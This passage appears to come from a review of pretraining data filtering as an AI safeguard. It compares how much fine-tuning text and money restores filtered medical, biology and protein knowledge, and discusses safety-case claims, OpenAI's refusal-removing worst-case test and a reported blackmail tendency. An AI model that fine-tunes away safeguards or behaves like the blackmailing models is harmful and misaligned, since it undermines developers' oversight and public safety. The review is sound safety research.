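One of their side experiments shows why a model's loss before an attack is a poor guide to its resistance. Optimizers use running averages of past gradients to update the weights. When ordinary training and gradient ascent shared these averages in a small model, its loss on medical articles was 11 nats above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.5 when the averages were separate. Yet both versions needed about the same amount of fine-tuning to catch up, because nearly all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps.

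### Why the budgets differ so much

The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' biology study had still not caught up after fine-tuning on about 3,000 times as much text as the document-filtered medical model needed. But that study tested models on factual questions, while the medical studies measured how well a model predicts every token in an article, including its grammar, headings, citations and stock phrases.

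The difference is large even within *DETER*, which also reports the probability each model assigns to correct answers to medical questions, a measure close to the biology study's completion test. Before fine-tuning, the document-filtered model with 521 million weights was 0.23 nats per token behind the unfiltered model on PubMed articles, so it gave the real next token about four fifths of the probability that the unfiltered model did. On correct medical answers it was 1.37 nats behind, or about a quarter of the probability.

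Glarou and Jaggi checked these answers again when each model caught up with the unfiltered model on PubMed text. The table gives the 521-million-weight models' loss on correct answers, in nats above the unfiltered model's.

| Protection | PubMed tokens used | Medical answers, before → after | General answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 million | 1.37 → 1.54 | 0.06 → 0.15 |
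| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.16 million | 5.35 → 1.63 | 0.24 → 0.16 |
| Token filtering | 0.18 million | 2.64 → 2.34 | 0.15 → 0.31 |
| DETER | 1.58 million | 5.33 → 2.32 | 0.28 → 0.71 |

The document-filtered model had caught up at predicting medical articles, but its medical answers had become slightly worse. Its loss on medical answers rose by 0.17 nats, which is between the increases for general answers (0.09) and biology answers (0.24). Fine-tuning on articles may have made the model worse at answering questions in general, which could hide a gain in medical knowledge. If that harm was about equal for all three kinds of answers, little or no medical gain was hidden.

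About three training steps most likely taught the model what a medical article looks like, but hardly any medicine it could use in an answer. This is an inference from the two sets of scores. A control could test it by fine-tuning the model on research articles from an unrelated field. If that closed most of the same gap, style and format would account for most of the recovery.

Catching up was also easier because the filtered model only had to match an unfiltered model that had received no PubMed fine-tuning. The unfiltered model would presumably have improved too if it had trained on the same articles.

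Fine-tuning the RMU model on 160,000 tokens reduced its loss on medical answers by 3.7 nats, but only to about the level of the document-filtered model. A few steps were enough to undo the suppression, but not to supply the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

DETER's twentyfold advantage also shrinks on this measure. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their largest model to about 16 million PubMed tokens, the DETER version still gave worse medical answers than the document-filtered version, but no longer did worse than the token-filtered one. Some of the remaining difference from document filtering may reflect damage beyond medical knowledge, since fine-tuning also made the 521-million-weight DETER model noticeably worse at general questions.

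The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues gives some independent support for the style explanation. They also measured text loss, but their filtered model had little new style to learn because it had already trained on other Wikipedia articles with the same format as the biology articles. The model needed at least 85 million tokens to catch up, equal to about 60 per cent of the biology text in the original training data.

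Style cannot explain the whole difference, though, because even the RMU model in that experiment needed 13 million tokens, nearly 90 times as many as in *DETER*. Shilov and colleagues also used over six times as many target-domain tokens per step, mixed in other articles, and may have used a lower learning rate.

The biology study differed from the medical ones in other ways that probably made catching up harder:

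- **Size of the gap.** Its models had nearly seven times as many weights as the largest models in *DETER* and trained on about 27 times as many tokens. A larger unfiltered model learns more rare facts, so a filtered one has more to make up. Rathi and Radford found that their unfiltered models with fewer than 1.8 billion weights were too weak for medical exam questions to show whether filtering worked.
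- **Breadth of the domain.** Medicine is a broad subject that overlaps with much ordinary text. The medical filters deliberately kept pages on public health, mental illness and pregnancy, which would help a model predict a typical medical article. The biology test asks for specialized facts, and learning one often doesn't help with the next.
- **Learning rate.** O'Brien and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002. Rathi and Radford used one 25 times as high for their largest model, after searching for the fastest. Larger models often need lower rates, but a broader search might have made the biology attack faster.

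One difference worked in the opposite direction, since the biology questions came from the fine-tuning papers themselves.

None of these studies isolates the effect of each difference. That would require fine-tuning the same filtered model on the same text and measuring both text loss and knowledge of independent facts as training continued. Until someone does this, the 100,000-token figure is best read as the amount of fine-tuning text needed to match an unfiltered model's predictions of medical prose, and 305 million tokens as an amount that was not enough to restore one set of specialized facts at one learning rate.

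### Why a large slowdown allows a cheap catch-up

A slowdown of 7,000 describes how inefficiently a model learns medicine from text that contains almost none. An attacker can use text that is entirely about medicine, so the figure doesn't mean they need 7,000 times as much computation. Similarly, someone learning French from the occasional phrase in English novels might need thousands of novels, but could make a start with one good textbook.

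Modest differences in loss also correspond to very large slowdowns. Loss typically falls as a small power of computation, L = A·C^(−α), so if filtering multiplies the loss by k at a given amount of computation, the slowdown is k^(1/α). If α = 0.05, for example, a loss 19 per cent higher gives a slowdown of about 30, and a loss 56 per cent higher gives one of about 7,000. A few steps of training on relevant text can achieve a reduction in loss that would take far more computation if most of the text were irrelevant.

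The filtered model also has the grammar, general knowledge and biology it needs to understand a medical article, so the attacker only has to supply what filtering removed.

Slowdown is a poor predictor of how much fine-tuning a safeguard will withstand. Rathi and Radford's token removal had over 200 times the slowdown of document filtering but took only about nine times as many tokens to overcome. In *DETER*, the same kind of token filtering took 2.2 times as many. In the Wikipedia experiment, an unfiltered model could have matched the gradient-routed model on biology with 1 per cent of the computation, a slowdown of 100. The two filters had slowdowns of 20 to 25, yet the strict filter took as many tokens to overcome as gradient routing.

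### What happens in larger models

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to catch up. That share can fall simply because pretraining grows, even if filtering is no weaker at larger scale. In *DETER*, overcoming document filtering took 130,000 tokens of fine-tuning in the smallest model and 100,000 in the largest. The share fell by a factor of 12, mostly because the largest model had trained on nine times as much text.

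*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports the opposite trend in models trained on protein sequences, with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed sequences. Larger models needed a larger share of the pretraining data to catch up.

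The two trends may be compatible. Every protein model trained on the same 315 billion tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text. At the standard rate of six operations per weight per token, the reported computation corresponds to roughly 0.3 to 0.5 billion fine-tuning tokens for the protein model with 150 million weights and 0.8 to 1.3 billion for the one with 3 billion. The larger model had 20 times as many weights but needed at most about four times as many fine-tuning tokens. If its pretraining data had also been 20 times as large, the ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining tokens would have been lower for the larger model.

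In one protein test, where prose style can't help, the models had to predict how mutations would affect viral proteins. Filtering had made the largest model significantly worse at this, and restoring the ability took about 270 to 390 million tokens by the same conversion. That is much closer to the biology study's budget than to the 100,000 tokens in *DETER*, although an amino acid is not equivalent to a word fragment.

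Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might become less effective beyond some model size, because sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. The experiments so far don't rule this out, since their largest filtered model has 6.9 billion weights.

Even fine-tuning with the larger budgets costs little. The protein study estimates that restoring its largest model costs 47 to 79 dollars, though the model became slightly worse at non-viral proteins. It also estimates that one fine-tuning run from the biology study cost about 50 dollars, assuming the reported 17 hours on two processors covered all four runs. If each run took that long, the cost would be about 170 dollars. The protein study describes its 50-dollar estimate as the cost of reversing the biology filter, but the filtered models still performed worse than the unfiltered one after those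 runs, so a full reversal would have cost more. Both estimates also assume that the attacker already has a suitable collection of text or sequences.

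## What safety assurance filtering can support

Filtering can support the claim that a model lacks the information needed for a dangerous task unless someone supplies it, and tests can roughly estimate how hard that information would be to supply. Filtering can rarely justify the stronger claim that the model is unable to do the task. Developers have published few details of how they filter. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have relied in biology mainly on controlling what users could get from capable models, rather than on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the models.

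### Three possible claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system's risks are acceptable. Some safety cases rest on the claim that the system is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. The table gives three versions of this claim for a system whose developer has filtered the weight of the bell in Quellmark's town hall out of the training data.

| Claim | What it means for the bell | Evidence needed |
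|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | No prompt and no retraining will make the model give the weight | A proof covering every input and every change to the weights |
| The model cannot do it without outside information | The model gives the weight only if the user's prompt or data contains or implies it | Attacks that carry no information about the bell fail, although they recover suppressed knowledge from other models |
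| Restoring it costs at least a stated amount | Nobody can teach the model the weight for less than, say, 100 dollars | A good reason to think that no cheaper attack exists |

An unqualified claim that a filtered model cannot perform a dangerous task is false for almost any model that can use information in its prompt. The filtered models in the biology study could answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt contained the relevant passage. The title of the University of Oxford's press release about that study, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, comes close to making the unqualified claim.

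A developer has a better chance of showing that a model cannot do something without outside information, but that claim must be limited to the weights rather than the whole product. Many AI products can search the web, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, points out that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still acquire it through such tools. If Quellmark's town guide is online, a filtered model with a search tool can find the bell's weight.

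### What failed attacks show

Claims about cost may seem the easiest to test, because researchers can attack a model and record what they spent. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Let R(B) be the highest score that any attacker could get from the model with a budget of B. If the best attack that testers try within that budget reaches a score of s, they know only that

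R(B) ≥ s.

To show that restoring a dangerous score s* requires more than B, the developer must prove that R(B) < s*. Failed attacks can't prove this, however many there are.

Experiments can lower the estimated cost of restoring a capability, but they cannot establish a minimum. Suppose a developer considers a score of 50 per cent dangerous, and five attacks costing up to 1,000 dollars raise a model's score from 25 to at most 30 per cent. A sixth attack might reach 31 per cent or 60 per cent. If it reaches 50 per cent for 300 dollars, the developer learns that restoring the capability costs no more than 300 dollars.

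Failed attacks are still useful evidence. Several researchers cited by O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that withstands many kinds of tampering probably lacks the internal mechanisms for the behaviour. This inference is stronger if the same attacks succeed on a model with suppressed knowledge, as fine-tuning on Wikipedia did on the circuit-broken models. A developer can honestly report which attacks failed, when, and with what data, settings and budget. The date matters most for open-weight models, because later attackers will have better methods to use on the same weights.

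### Capabilities that survive a filter

Even a filter that classifies every document correctly can fail to remove a capability, because models combine information from many documents. As a mild example, Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 learned some French from English pages. A filter designed to remove French pages would probably have kept those pages.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact that none of its training documents stated. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between cities. Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos appeared only under code names, such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded one, so that the model couldn't locate it from a close neighbour.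 They also added noise, so that the model couldn't match the distances to figures it had memorized. Each coded city had 5,045 training examples.

They then asked the models new kinds of questions without letting them reason in writing. Across ten fine-tuned models, the models correctly named the city behind a code name 56 per cent of the time and gave the right local food a 57 per cent probability when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. Three exact distances are usually enough to fix a point on the globe, so the training examples together contained ample information about each location, and the models had already learned which city was there.

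Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the cities, even with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned models therefore probably worked out the locations during training rather than when they answered.

Another task required the models to combine over a hundred pieces of evidence. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The models were trained on individual flips, and Treutlein and colleagues tried to identify the coin each model had been trained on from the probabilities it later gave for the coin's bias. They succeeded for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

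GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which the researchers compared them, but both were unreliable on more complicated patterns. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought that current models were unlikely to make such inferences about real hazards, but models are far more capable now. The fine-tuning data consisted entirely of hints, whereas pretraining would scatter them among irrelevant documents. This could make the inference harder, although the greater variety of pretraining data might make it easier.

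*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines models' related ability to use facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples in later training. A model might therefore combine an attacker's examples with facts that a filter left in the pretraining data, and infer more than it could from either alone.

Filters that check one document or token at a time aren't designed to catch facts that can be inferred only by combining many documents. Rathi and Radford also note that their classifier looks for text about the target domain, so it may miss text that builds a capability without mentioning the subject. Their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, but a developer training the most capable model yet would have no better model to label its data.

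Skills can also emerge from general ability. Claude Opus 5 outperformed its predecessor, Opus 4.8, at cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the company did not specifically train it for cybersecurity and attributes its skill there to general improvement. Removing documents about hacking might do little to reduce a skill that a model can build from ordinary programming.

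### What the missing data costs

O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. Their main attack used papers from the WMDP project, which spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. They infer that suitable training data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require significant expert help. Data on real hazards could be harder to assemble than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute.

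The 200,000 dollars is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay, because it also covers test questions and subjects other than biology. But even if only a tenth of it was spent on choosing the biology papers, that 20,000 dollars would be over 100 times the estimated computing cost of a fine-tuning run in the biology study.

Public literature and capable models might make the data much easier to collect. For example, a classifier that picks out relevant public documents might partly replace expert selection, although the one in the biology study learned from expert-labelled examples.

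Developers already use models to write data on hazardous subjects. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they had a version of Claude without safeguards write the harmful ones (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned a model partly on data that another model generated to target the first model's weakest biology skill, but it still fell short of human experts at that skill (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Neither team measured how much money the generated data saved or how well it would replace expert-selected text.

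Anyone with a model that will write accurate text on the target domain has less need to restore a filtered one. This limits the threat from generated data, but not from published research, which anyone can read.

Assembling the data is probably hardest for novices. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their datasets took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have. A group that includes a trained biologist might find it fairly easy to choose the papers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to its effect. To estimate the effort and expertise required, researchers could give people with different levels of training the same budget, let them use current models to assemble harmless substitute data, and measure how much capability each dataset restored.

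### Knowledge and dispositions

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Removing toxic text has sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies from 2025, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind WMDP). Both teams trained models on data filtered for toxic or otherwise harmful content, then gave them safety training. Some of these models were more vulnerable to certain kinds of prompt than models trained on unfiltered data and given the same kind of safety training.

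Both teams proposed that a model sometimes needs to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. For example, a model that has read very few insults may find it hard to learn which replies are insulting. O'Brien and colleagues think this proposed explanation applies to dispositions, which require no precise knowledge, but not to scientific facts. They also ran further attacks on Maini and colleagues' models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning either.

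Filtering the examples used after pretraining has similar problems. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits that models pick up when fine-tuned on another model's answers. The traits included confusion about the date and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with ones from a different model removed both traits, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. The remaining answers must have been enough to pass the traits on, and Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the data were responsible. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that later training can erode the benefit of filtering in image models too, even if it uses only safe data.

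Rathi and Radford tested whether a model without medical knowledge would be bad at recognizing medical questions it should refuse, as it might be if models need to understand harm to avoid it. They trained their largest chat models to refuse health questions but answer general ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

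Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered models only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is easier than recognizing toxicity, because toxic remarks often use words that also appear in harmless text. Another of their tests supports this, since the filtered models' internal activity distinguished medical from non-medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered model's did, but was worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore probably train such a model to refuse all questions in the target domain, but might struggle to make it refuse questions about only one part of it.

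This may also explain why the document-filtered model failed. Its training documents still contained stray medical words, so those words would have been more familiar to it. Whatever the reason, the result shows that filtering doesn't always make refusal training easier. Refusals also offer little protection in an open-weight model, since fine-tuning can remove them.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

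Chen and colleagues tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They used a small language model to score each document for harmfulness and discarded those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed (33.7 − 30.8)/(33.7 − 25), or about a third, of the score above chance. The remaining two thirds could reflect hazardous knowledge the filter missed, related knowledge it was designed to keep, or shortcuts in the test. Scores on the harmless tests, including general knowledge, code and prose, did not fall significantly.

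The experiment also shows why a classifier's accuracy is weak evidence that a filter works. A larger model with written instructions sorted documents written by Claude better than Chen and colleagues' other classifiers did. But when they combined it with the small classifier to filter real training data, the trained model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly. They suspect that the generated documents differed too much from real ones. Developers therefore need to test the model trained on the filtered data as well as the classifier.

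Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work. Their results therefore support a claim about how much the unmodified model knows, but not about how hard it would be to restore the missing knowledge.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI filtered hazardous content, especially about biology, from the pretraining data for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. It also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets. To assess the risk of release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger version as dangerous as they could and measured the result, so OpenAI's case for releasing the model did not depend on showing that it lacked hazardous knowledge.

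The assumed attacker had machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to train such a model from scratch. After further training, the model almost never refused unsafe requests. Its scores on many biology tests rose substantially, partly because it refused less often and partly because it had become more capable.

The altered model still did worse than o3, another OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and it led by only one point on that test. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In external tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model, with a web browser.

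OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company used these results to assess whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model was below High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

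The advantage of this approach over arguing from the model's ignorance is that it measures what a well-funded attacker might achieve, wherever the capability comes from. The assumed budget was thousands of times the estimated computing cost of a run in the biology study. But a stronger attack could exist, and the conclusion applies only to the methods of 2025, while the weights remain available to anyone who develops better methods.

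The reduction in biology data had no clear effect. OpenAI's o4-mini had about the same general ability as gpt-oss, but its biology data was not reduced. After both models received the same training against refusals, they performed similarly in biology. This comparison is loose because the models may differ in other ways. Halving a dataset is also much weaker than removing it. If a fact appears in five documents and the developer drops half of all documents at random, the chance of losing all five is about 1 in 32.

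Wallace and colleagues suggest that the result might be reassuring in one respect. If extra biology text made so little difference in pretraining, an attacker may not gain much by adding it back. But this would also mean that reducing the biology text had offered little protection.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can seldom check developers' claims about filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged whether the filtering worked. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could certainly do such filtering, "and who knows if they do it". She attributed the secrecy to competition and concern about copyright.

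Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among the methods it used to filter Opus 5's training data, but doesn't name hazardous subjects. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Its stated protections, none of which requires the model to lack knowledge of these weapons, are real-time classifiers, access controls, rewards for reporting flaws, threat intelligence, rapid responses to newly found ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the weights.

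OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also remains highly capable in biology, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the external classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused one category of dangerous request. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. OpenAI could fix this with an update because the problem was a failure to refuse, whereas removing the underlying knowledge from a finished model would have been much harder.

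Some developers filter mainly for other purposes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data, but leaves filtering tailored to individual harms to future work. Developers of open-weight biological models have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to release them, but the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that leaving some viral sequences out of the training data was not necessarily a durable safeguard.

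### Closed and open weights

For a closed model, filtering is a useful backup when other safeguards fail. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's biology classifiers were inactive for 133 million contractor exchanges over 11 months. Pretraining filters can't lapse this way, and they would also limit what thieves gained by stealing the weights, at least until the thieves retrained the model.

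Filtering could also make a closed model easier to monitor. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model without the filtered knowledge would have to reason at length about the target domain before it could help with a dangerous request. This would give classifiers more text to check for misuse.

The main drawback of filtering is that legitimate users lose the same knowledge. After releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic took several weeks to consult experts, rewrite the rules for its biology classifier and retrain it to allow more harmless requests. If a pretraining filter removed too much, the model itself would need further training.

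Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer would not need to train the second model from scratch, because filtering has most of its effect early in training and the removed material could be added later. They think this would be reasonably efficient for a developer but expensive for an attacker. Much of the developer's advantage presumably comes from having kept the removed data.

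Anthropic currently offers different levels of access without pretraining a separate model for each. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two forms of one model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional restrictions in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic has also experimented with GRAM, an alternative to filtering that could control access to dangerous capabilities more robustly. It has not applied GRAM to any Claude model or tested it at the scale of the most advanced ones. Anthropic warns that some capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM could separate them cleanly.

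The claim that a model cannot do something without outside information is more useful for a closed model, because the developer can screen prompts, restrict search tools and refuse fine-tuning requests. With open weights, users control the prompts, tools and fine-tuning, so the developer can at most estimate the resources needed to undo the filtering.

O'Brien, who co-led the biology study, considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien writes that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". A robust safeguard would also have to stop a model from learning the target domain after release or reasoning about it when a user supplies the material. O'Brien thinks this will require new science, not just wider use of existing methods.
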